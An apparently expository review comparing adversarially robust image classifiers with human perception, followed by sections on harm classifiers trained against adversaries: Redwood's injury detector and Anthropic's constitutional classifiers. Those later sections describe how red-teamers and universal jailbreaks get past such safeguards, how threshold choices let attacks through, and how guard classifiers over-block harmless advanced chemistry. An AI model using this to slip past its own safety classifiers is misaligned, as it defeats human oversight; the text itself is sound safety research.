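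Deep, narrow networks have proved more robust than shallow, wide ones. This might count against superposition as an explanation of adversarial vulnerability if narrow layers have more superposition, but it isn't clear that they do. Two networks with the same number of neurons that learn the same features could have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape.

### Inverting a representation

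Inverting a representation shows more of what a network has kept than a gradient does, because a gradient describes only tiny changes to one picture. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered an unrelated starting picture to bring its representation (the activations in the layer before the output) as close as possible to that of a target picture. Ilyas and colleagues used essentially the same method to rebuild CIFAR-10.

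With an ordinary ResNet50, the final picture had nearly the same representation as the target but often still looked like the starting picture. With an adversarially trained ResNet50, the final picture resembled the target, though not exactly, and this held for different starting pictures.

The researchers then limited the l2 length of the change. A small change brought the ordinary network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network needed a change far larger than those it was trained to resist. Adversarial training guarantees nothing about changes that large, yet it evidently still affects how the representation responds to them. Inversion also worked on pictures from classes absent from the training data.

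In a related test, Engstrom and colleagues altered a picture to make a single activation in a network as large as possible. This produced recognisable features when they used the robust network, but mostly patterns that meant nothing to people when they used the ordinary one.

These results suggest that a robust representation contains much of what people see in a picture. Like accurate probes, they don't show which parts of the representation determine the classifier's answer.

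### Model metamers

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) measured how well people recognise artificial inputs called model metamers. The researchers made each one by adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network as a natural picture or sound. Later stages receive their input from that stage, so their activations also match, and the network gives the same answer for both inputs. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the natural input.

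Participants sorted natural pictures and metamers into 16 categories. With metamers from ordinary networks, they did worse the later the network stage used to generate them, and for the last stages they were close to guessing. Many of these metamers looked like noise to people, although the networks recognised them as accurately as they recognised natural pictures. Larger training sets, training without labels and training that reduced reliance on texture did not eliminate this mismatch.

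The metamers of all five adversarially trained image networks were easier for people to recognise. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so adding noise alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures, and with only 16 options to choose from, people can do better than chance even on badly distorted images. The results were much the same in networks that recognise spoken words.

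A more robust network did not necessarily have more recognisable metamers. The correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73 across 26 image networks, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network design. The two were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers. Robust accuracy therefore does not measure what makes metamers easier to recognise after adversarial training.

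Metamers that people failed to recognise were usually hard for other networks to recognise too. This suggests that each ordinary network fails to detect some differences between images that other networks detect, and that adversarial training removes some of these failures, much as it seems to remove some of the network-specific flaws that Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

If a network labels a metamer "dog" and people see only noise, the network has failed to match the concept, though on an input that no camera would produce. Passing the metamer test shows less than failing it, because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a system that merely copied its input would pass.

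### Predicting and controlling brain responses

Neuroscientists use image networks to predict how neurons respond to pictures. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. The researchers recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region involved in recognising objects. On natural pictures, the two networks predicted the neurons' responses almost equally well.

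The researchers then used each network to alter pictures so that a neuron's predicted response would rise or fall in steps, and showed the pictures to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's pictures changed the neurons' firing reliably and roughly as predicted, giving much stronger control than the ordinary network's. The robust network's changes strengthened contours, such as face-like curves, whereas the ordinary network's mainly affected textures, such as fur-like patterns.

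*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found that the image changes that ordinary networks are most sensitive to do not carry over to other network designs, whereas those for robust networks do and are also meaningful to people. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used an adversarially trained ResNet50 to design image changes that shift the activity of a population of IT neurons in a chosen direction.

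*Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) found an even sharper contrast for human hearing. It used brain scans of people listening to sounds to compare an ordinary speech-recognition network with an adversarially trained version. The two networks predicted responses to natural sounds about equally well, largely because their predictions were almost the same. The researchers therefore synthesised sounds for which the predictions were as unrelated as possible and played them to six new participants. The robust network's predictions remained accurate throughout the auditory cortex, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Their full paper of August 2026 also reports a substantial improvement across the entire auditory cortex.

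Tests that use only natural pictures and sounds can miss large differences between networks. This may be why Feather and colleagues found that standard brain-prediction scores revealed little about how recognisable a network's metamers were to people. But a network can have features that resemble the brain's and still weigh them badly when it assigns a category.

### Image changes that alter what people see

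The most direct behavioural evidence comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who used robust networks to design image changes that stopped most people from reporting the original animal when choosing from nine animal categories. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's choices.

Images altered using the robust networks could also push people towards a particular answer. With an l2 budget of 30, participants chose the category the researchers had selected in advance 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending the original with a picture from the selected category, within the same budget, had no such effect. A change of this size is fairly small, since two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart and random noise of length 30 doesn't alter what people see. The method also worked 55% of the time on arbitrary pictures from the internet.

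Networks trained with an l2 budget of 3 were the most effective. Those trained with an l2 budget of 1 were much less effective, and those trained against l-infinity attacks were clearly weaker than the l2 networks. In the earlier background tests, however, l2 training most consistently increased reliance on backgrounds. Adversarial training can apparently make a network more like people in one respect while making it less like them in another.

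Even in this experiment, the match was only partial. Gaziv and colleagues also tested people against a second network of the same design, which was trained separately and not targeted by the attack. People typically needed changes about twice as large as this network did to make as many errors. Suppose a picture of a dog gradually becomes a cat, and the network's label switches to "cat" at a distance of 10 from the original, while most people switch at 20. At 30, both label the picture "cat", so the change has transferred from the network to people, but their labels differ for every picture between 10 and 20.

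The method also looks only for changes that affect the network, so it would miss any that people notice but that do not affect the network. People must also choose one of nine answers, even when they see a dog with a few cat-like features. Changes that transfer from networks to people therefore do not settle whether the two have the same category boundaries, and the comparison by Reznik and colleagues suggests that they often do not.

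## Where robust image classifiers and people disagree about categories

Ordinary test pictures show little about whether a network and people draw the line between two categories in the same place, because any accurate classifier gives most of these pictures the same labels people do. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the picture. Owners often photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could therefore match people on almost every new picture from the same sources without using anything about the animal.

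Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by testing networks on images that are not photographs. One examines where robust networks draw the boundaries between categories, and the other examines how wide a range of images a network accepts as belonging to a category.

### Images that make two classifiers disagree

A controversial stimulus is an input to which two classifiers confidently give different labels. A person can't agree with both, so any human answer is evidence against at least one of them. Researchers can make the image without knowing the right label or assuming that a small change preserves the category, an assumption that causes problems for norm-bounded attacks.

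Golan and colleagues made images that two classifiers label differently by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels. For an image that classifier A labels 7 and classifier B labels 3, they raised the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for a 7, one minus A's probability for a 3, B's probability for a 3, and one minus B's probability for a 7. The smallest number is high only if each classifier detects its assigned digit and not the other. The researchers did this for nine MNIST classifiers and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, and asked people to rate how likely each category was to be present.

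On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary networks. Only a hybrid network, trained both to label images and to model what images look like, did better overall, but not on the controversial images alone. On MNIST, a network trained against l2 attacks was among the better predictors, but one trained against l-infinity attacks was not. No classifier in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

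When researchers designed an image to make two robust networks disagree, people often recognised nothing in it. Both networks are wrong in such cases, which is common in this kind of research. In the Zuckerman Institute's August 2026 interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong". But a confident label for a meaningless image is weak evidence about the boundary between two real categories, since ordinary training only teaches a classifier to tell objects from one another.

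### Recognisable images from a generator

Reznik and colleagues solved this in November 2026 by searching only among images that a picture generator can produce. They used BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

1. They picked two robust classifiers and gave each a target class, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
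2. A search program proposed 22 settings of the generator at a time. Each setting consisted of the 128 numbers and two more that control the mixture of the two classes.
3. Both classifiers labelled the resulting pictures, and the program moved towards the settings with the lowest loss.
4. The program repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

The loss for a picture x was:

loss = −log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(race car | x)

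The loss is close to zero only if both classifiers give their targets a high probability. It is 0.21 if both probabilities are 0.9, and 2.31 if one is 0.99 and the other is 0.1.

The four classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained on ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Four classifiers form six pairs, and the eight classes (four animals and four vehicles) form 56 ordered pairs. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in total. They did not restrict these images to within 4/255 of a photograph, so the images lie outside the region where adversarial training controls a network's outputs.

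Sixty people each judged 168 images, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two target classes without a time limit and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The measure of agreement was how often a classifier favoured the same one of the two classes as an individual participant. The table covers only the images made to target the classifier in question:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Agreement with participants |
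|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Guessing would match a participant's choice 50% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine people who saw an image matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of other people agreed with them at least 92.6% of the time.

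### Why the average had to be 50%

The four percentages in the table look worse for the classifiers than they are, because they would average exactly 50% with any participants and any classifiers. The two classifiers behind an image always disagree about it, and participants had to choose one of the two labels, so each choice matches exactly one classifier.

The experiment could still have shown that one classifier matched people better than the others. If ResNet-101 had human-like boundaries and matched people 86% of the time, and the other three were equally good, each of those three would have scored 14% on the images it shared with ResNet-101 and 50% on the rest, or 38% overall. Reznik and colleagues tested this by simulating human choices from one classifier's preferences, with as much variation between people as in the real data. That classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the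 images targeting it.

This reply counters the claim that chance-level agreement was inevitable for every classifier. If any of the four had the boundaries of an average person, it would have agreed with people more often than chance, so none of them does. But the result doesn't show how far any of them is from those boundaries. Suppose two classifiers each match people on all but one image in a million and never make the same mistake. A search for images on which they disagree would find only those rare mistakes, and the two classifiers would still average 50% agreement with people on those images.

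The comparison with other participants is also uneven, because nobody searched for images on which two particular people disagree. On such images, the two would average 50% agreement with a third person choosing between the same two options. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have similar weak spots, which are hard to find because researchers cannot test a person on thousands of trial images as they can a network.

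They also calculated a score that gives more weight to images on which both the classifier and the participant were confident. It runs from −1 to 1, and its average is not fixed by how the images were constructed, because two classifiers can disagree with different degrees of confidence. The score was 0.148 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.102 for ResNet-101, and not significantly above zero for the two transformers. The convolutional networks' judgments therefore corresponded weakly with people's, which the simple percentages could not show.

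### Classifiers that the search did not target

Classifiers that had no part in making the images provide better evidence, because their average agreement with people is not fixed. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four original classifiers only on images made with the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of what the search had exploited was therefore specific to the targeted network, just as many metamers reflect what one particular network ignores.

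The researchers then tested 17 other robust ImageNet classifiers on all 1,008 images. They took these from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, and left out close relatives of the original four. The classifiers agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time, which is 14 percentage points higher than the classifiers' average (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

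Comparing one classifier with one person is fairer than comparing with the majority of other participants, because a majority averages out individual quirks. On these images, the robust classifiers differed from people more than people differed from each other. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share a single alternative way of dividing the categories.

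Even in this study, the images came from a search for robust classifiers' mistakes. The 17 networks had similar training goals and often similar designs, so they probably shared some weaknesses that the participants did not have. The networks and participants would presumably agree more often on randomly selected BigGAN images. The study also used only eight of ImageNet's thousand classes and left out networks trained against l2 attacks, although such networks did better in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

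The new study did not test an ordinary network, so the 67.3% does not show whether adversarial training helped or harmed agreement. The older CIFAR-10 results suggest that it helps. The new study does show that a network with high robust accuracy still has category boundaries recognisably unlike a person's.

Reznik and colleagues also checked whether the more robust of the 17 networks agreed more with people. They correlated each of two agreement measures with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy and network size. None of the six correlations, which ranged from −0.312 to 0.147, was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before correcting for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate link. It would probably have detected a strong one, since the networks' robust accuracies ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%.

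### How much a network accepts as a cat

A network can also differ from people by accepting images that show no object. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the full set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold. For the class "cat" and a threshold of 0.9, it is:

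{ x : p(cat | x) > 0.9 }

Here, x can be any image of the right size with colour values between 0 and 1, whether or not it resembles a photograph. This set is too large to list, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled from it. They began with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels in the direction that raised the probability of "cat", keeping the values between 0 and 1. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. This is essentially an attack that starts from noise and has no perturbation budget.

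To measure how widely the samples spread, they used the participation ratio. One first finds the independent directions in which the samples vary and the variance λ along each. Then:

participation ratio = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If the samples have variances of 1, 1 and 1 in three directions, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. With variances of 1, 1 and 0, it is 2²/2 = 2. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is 10²/66, or about 1.5, because one direction accounts for most of the variance. The ratio therefore counts directions according to how much of the variance they account for.

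A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the highest possible ratio is 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues also used a second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, which gives only a lower limit for the networks:

| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by an ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
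| Accepted by the most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |
| Photographs of one class | About 10 | 20 to 24 |

Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks was trained to lower it. The same trend appeared on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a network trained to match images with descriptions, had a ratio above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and one just as high for a string of random letters.

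Most of the samples looked like noise to the researchers, even those from fairly robust networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable samples. One with 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and these classes had some of the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140. For those classes, the network seems to be confident only when an image contains something that people can see too. As with readable gradients, this does not show that the network uses only the visible animal.

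### From dimension to adversarial examples

Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension is the reason adversarial examples exist. If the set of "cat" images extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog will be close to some member of it. They illustrate this with a set shaped like an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately:

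(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R measures the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With the radii the researchers chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

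The measurements on real networks followed the same pattern. The squared distance from random noise to the set was about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimensions and close to zero for those with the highest. Distances from photographs were slightly smaller and showed the same trend.

The formula is less helpful in explaining why robust networks still fail. For CIFAR-10, it gives a squared distance of about 470 at 250 dimensions and 510 at 10 dimensions, so closing the whole remaining gap to photographs would move the set of confidently accepted images only slightly further away. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3, yet it still defeats the most robust networks on about a quarter of pictures. The attack only has to change the label, not make the network 90% confident in a new one, so the category boundary can be very close even when the set of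 confidently accepted images is far away.

### The images people would accept

A more basic problem with the comparison is that Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs for people but everything above a confidence threshold for the network. People also confidently recognise sketches, oddly coloured objects and pictures with some noise, none of which is in a collection of photographs. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) found that at a noise width of 0.1, human accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%, while the accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary network of the time, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%.

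If a person accepts a little noise in every pixel, the set of images that person calls a cat has some extent in all 3,072 directions. In the strict sense, its dimension is then as high as a network's. The participation ratio reacts differently, depending on which images one adds. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose photographs of cats vary in ten directions with a variance of 20 in each:

| Images that people might accept | Participation ratio |
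|---|---|
| The photographs alone | 10 |
| The photographs with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every value | 11 |
| The photographs shrunk to a quarter of the frame, with strong noise around them | 220 |

Mild noise has almost no effect because its variance in any one direction is tiny. Strong noise around the object has a large effect, and a smaller object would raise the ratio further. A cat 16 pixels across may be too small to recognise, but shrinking the object would also raise the ratio in larger pictures, where an object filling a quarter of the frame is easily big enough. The figure for people could therefore be about 10 or several hundred, depending on which images are included, and the most robust networks' figure of 250 is not clearly higher.

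The figure for ordinary networks also depends on how the researchers sampled. They drew a million samples, and a million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063. A tiny change to a noise image is enough for an ordinary network to classify it as a cat with high confidence, so the network's samples are still almost pure noise, and their ratio of 3,060 mostly describes the starting images. Starting from plain grey images could give a very different number. The dimension and the distance are also related, because samples that have to move further from the noise keep less of its variation.

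A set with a high dimension can still fill very little of image space, although Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a high dimension means the set fills nearly all of it. For example, a cube with sides of 0.9 inside a cube with sides of 1 has all 3,072 dimensions but less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of the volume. A network also cannot be more than 90% confident in two classes at once, so the sets for the ten CIFAR-10 classes don't overlap, and on average each can cover at most a tenth of the space. Networks may accept exponentially more images than people do, but these measurements do not establish that.

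Ordinary networks confidently identify cats or trucks in images that people see as noise, whichever human comparison set is used. The trend across networks also holds, because Salvatore and colleagues sampled all of them in much the same way, but part of it may come from differences in confidence. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the CIFAR-10 test pictures they get right, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A threshold of 90% is therefore much stricter for a robust network and may exclude many of the photographs it labels correctly. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

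### Whether greater robustness brings more agreement

Salvatore and colleagues found that networks became more like people as robust accuracy rose, and Reznik and colleagues found no such relationship. The two results are compatible because Salvatore's 18 CIFAR-10 networks ranged from no robustness to the best available, whereas Reznik's 17 ImageNet networks were all robust. A large difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks can produce a correlation in the first set and not appear in the second. Feather and colleagues had found the same pattern with metamers.

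The studies also measured different abilities. A network can learn to reject many images that people reject, such as noise it once classified as cats, and still draw the boundary between lions and race cars in a different place than people do. Greater robustness might therefore keep removing meaningless images from a category without improving the boundary between categories, though nobody has measured both in the same networks.

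Broader comparisons suggest that the relationship between robustness and similarity to people depends on the test. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested 118 image networks against l-infinity attacks and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a collection that measures how closely networks match brains and behaviour. The average score for matching human behaviour explained only 7.1% of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest attack budget, 0.25/255, and had no significant relationship with it at 0.5/255 or 1/255. The average score for matching neural recordings explained up to 13%. Many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness at the larger budgets.

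A preference for shape over texture was an exception. Networks that labelled a cat-shaped object with an elephant's skin as a cat tended to be more robust. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, that among five ResNet50s, stronger adversarial training always meant a stronger preference for shape. People share this preference, but they also tolerate distortion, whereas the same networks became worse at handling random distortions as training grew stronger. Turning the picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

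There may also be little room for further gains. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data and predicted from the results that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, about their estimate of human accuracy under the same attacks. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The best network in Bunzel's 2026 survey was less than two percentage points ahead of theirs. A network could also match the human score by being right on different pictures, so the score alone would not show that it shared people's categories.

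Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the members of each class look like, as well as to tell the classes apart. Such training could shape a network's answers far from the training pictures, where adversarial training gives no guidance. The hybrid CIFAR-10 network of Golan and colleagues provides some evidence for this. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) provides more. It turned image generators into classifiers and tested them on 17 sets of distorted or stylised pictures. Imagen, which generates pictures from text, came closer than any earlier model to making mistakes on the same pictures as people, but its mistakes still matched a person's much less closely than two people's mistakes match each other. Nobody has yet tested such classifiers on controversial images at the scale of ImageNet.

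## Harmful-content classifiers trained against adversaries

Even a small edit to a text can change its meaning, so a perturbation budget cannot guarantee that the meaning is preserved. The most direct way to make a harm detector robust is therefore to have people or programs try to defeat it, then train it on what they find. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in 2022 with a detector of injuries in stories. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has since trained classifiers on simulated attacks to guard its models. Both organisations made their classifiers harder to defeat, but this does not show whether the classifiers learned where harm begins.

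### A detector of injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that filters the output of a story-writing program. The program reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth, which the classifier has to reject if it adds a physical injury. The researchers treated a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure by a more powerful AI, so they wanted as close to zero misses as possible.

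The labellers worked from a written definition of the concept. To count as harmful, the new sentence must, on the most natural reading, introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or show that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. The injury must have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death count. If a character has already cut himself and now remarks that it doesn't hurt, the new sentence is harmless, although both "cut" and "hurt" appear. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and "unsure" counted as "yes" in training.

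The first training set had 166,210 snippets based on fan fiction, about 10% of them injurious. Injuries are rare in randomly chosen passages, so the researchers searched for likely passages using rules, such as the word "sliced" appearing near a weapon with no mention of food. The rules tilted the collection towards scenes of open violence, but they did not decide the labels, because the program then wrote a new fourth sentence for each passage and people labelled the result.

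Three rounds of adversarial training followed. Contractors first wrote 1,492 snippets to try to get injuries past the classifier. A language model then paraphrased such snippets, adding 12,514 more. In the last round, contractors produced another 4,904 with software that helped them revise a text until the classifier passed it. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round and kept the total number of snippets constant. Unlike ordinary classifiers, all of these, including the baseline from before the first round, were also trained on slightly perturbed inputs.

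### What two misses in 2,447 show

The classifier scores each snippet from 0% to 100% for how likely it is to be harmful, and rejects those that score above a threshold. The researchers looked for the lowest threshold at which human raters judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. For the final classifier, this was 0.18%.

The misses and rejections below come from 100,033 new snippets, which the researchers had not selected for injuries:

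| | Before the three rounds | After the three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure, but it did not reduce the misses on ordinary snippets, which were already rare because of the threshold. The final classifier rejected about 26,000 snippets, of which only 9% were injurious. The false rejections mattered little in a story-writing program, which can propose another sentence.

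The low miss rate is still informative. A classifier that rejected a quarter of all snippets at random would have missed about 1,800 new injuries. This one missed only two while rejecting 26% of snippets, though a detector of fights, hospitals and illness might achieve that as well.

A few of the wrongly rejected snippets suggest that the classifier may respond to injury-related wording even when there is no new injury. Ziegler and colleagues list four, picked at random from those that every version of the classifier rejected. Three fit this pattern, two because someone has a cut before the new sentence begins and one because someone "could have been killed". But four examples are very few, and at such a low threshold a rejection may only mean that the classifier assigned a small probability to injury.

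### Two explanations for the remaining failures

The failures contractors found in the final classifier tended to be less serious than those in the baseline, and more often involved an injury that the text only implied. This comparison rests on one researcher's blind ratings of only ten examples per classifier.

The change could mean that the classifier came to understand explicit injury better, since implied injuries are harder to recognise and would be the last it learned to catch. But the classifier may have merely learned more injury-related words and phrases. Contractors would then have to avoid those phrases to get past it, and an injury described without them is usually implied.

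The contractors also had a reason to write unclear cases, because they had to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them, the labellers also had no "unsure" option for the test snippets, so many borderline texts were labelled "injurious". Some of the classifier's failures may be texts that careful judges would disagree about.

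A test that varies the wording and the injury separately could tell the two explanations apart:

| | Injury-related wording | No injury-related wording |
|---|---|---|
| New injury | Both kinds of classifier give a high score | Only a classifier with the concept gives a high score |
| No new injury | Only a wording detector gives a high score | Both give a low score |

The informative cases are the top right, such as a plainly worded injury without the usual vocabulary, and the bottom left, such as "The news broke his heart." Because the threshold is so low, comparing scores would be better than counting rejections. A classifier that has the concept should give the injurious text in each pair the higher score, even when the harmless one has more injury-related words. If adversarial training taught the classifier about injury, the final version should order more pairs correctly than the baseline.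 None of the tests in the 2022 paper compares scores this way.

### The researchers' own reassessment

The Redwood researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive and that they had not produced a robust classifier. With the software's help, one of them needed only about an hour to find a text that the classifier passed even though a character plainly dies in it.

They also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising signs that a text had been written to defeat it. This cue was useful in the training data, where 62% of the snippets made with the software were injurious, compared with 10% of the original ones. The odds of an injury were therefore about 15 times higher in snippets made with the software (62 to 38, compared with 10 to 90). A classifier that detected only that a text looked edited could reasonably raise its score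 from 0.02% to 0.3%, which is above the threshold of 0.18%.

A follow-up check fits this explanation. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier classified more than 99% of a held-out set of such snippets as harmless, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. It had not learned to recognise these injuries with any confidence, and any protection it had gained came from small changes at very low scores. One could test for the editing cue directly by revising harmless snippets with the same software and checking whether their scores rise.

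The editing style would be a spurious feature that adversarial training had introduced. The researchers thought that a larger model, more frequent retraining and rewards for finding blatant failures might have worked better. Their classifier had 304 million weights, far fewer than the language models that companies now use as classifiers.

### Written lists of harmful and harmless content

Anthropic's approach starts from a written description of the concept. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guard models, which are language models that label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. They are meant mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get around its safeguards on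 most questions in a dangerous field.

The description, which the researchers call a constitution, is a list of categories in plain language. One version covers chemical weapons, and its categories combine two properties:

| | Chemistry | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The intended concept: help with acquiring, making or using chemical weapons | Insider trading, fake identity documents |
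| Harmless | School chemistry, cleaning products, fermentation | Workout plans, film reviews |

Only the top left should trigger the classifier. A classifier that had learned to detect chemistry would also flag the bottom left, and one that had learned to detect harm in general would also flag the top right. Some harmless entries, such as the purification of natural gas or access to a college laboratory, also reuse words from the harmful list. They come close to matched pairs, in which two texts have similar wording but only one is an example of the concept.

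A language model without safety training then writes requests and responses for every category. The researchers vary these by translating and paraphrasing them, and add ordinary harmless conversations. For the prototype that outsiders tried to break, they also trained on attacks generated by a model. They left the generated attacks out of the chemical-weapons version because the accompanying examples labeled harmless were so similar to the harmful categories that the labels became unreliable. Neither version fits the strict definition of adversarial training, since the generated attacks did not have to defeat the current classifier.

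Classifiers built from a version of Claude that already had safety training did worse than those built from a version without it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had given the model a broader idea of harm, which interfered with learning the narrower one.

### Why harmless examples make a classifier harder to defeat

The harmless categories make the classifier more robust, as well as reducing false alarms as one would expect. A classifier trained with synthetic examples from these categories was over 40% more robust than one trained without them, even though both were trained on the pool of ordinary conversations. Leaving out any one of the three harmless groups in the table also reduced performance, most clearly for the classifier that reads responses.

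The connection comes from how researchers set the threshold. They allow only a certain false positive rate, so the highest-scoring harmless texts determine how low the threshold can go. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the top 1% of harmless texts score above 0.9 because the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry. The threshold must then be 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on better harmless examples lets researchers lower the threshold to 0.3, the classifier catches that attack even though its score hasn't changed.

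A harm detector's robustness figure means little without its false positive rate at the same threshold, because a classifier that blocked everything would resist every attack.

### False alarms in different populations

The best-known results on constitutional classifiers come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of them reported an attack that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak.

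The chemical-weapons version was much less restrictive, but the researchers tested it only with automated attacks. The guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds that were not in the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. False alarms varied greatly with the questions:

| Test population | Blocked or refused |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
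| 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test written by experts at graduate level | 26.05% |

The 0.38 points correspond to about 19 conversations, and *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, describes the increase as not statistically significant. The rate for GPQA is about 70 times as high. Such errors are hard to see in ordinary traffic because few people ask advanced chemistry questions. If such questions made up 1% of conversations and the classifier blocked 26% of them, they would add only 0.26 points to the overall rate.

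A classifier could pass the first two kinds of test without knowing the difference between harmful and harmless chemistry. Suppose it blocks everything that looks like advanced chemistry, and that such questions make up 0.3% of traffic. It would be hard to defeat, because an attacker would have to disguise the subject as well as the intention. Its false positive rate on ordinary traffic would be only about 0.3%, even though it would block every harmless question in advanced chemistry. Only a test with harmful and harmless questions of equal technical difficulty would reveal this problem.

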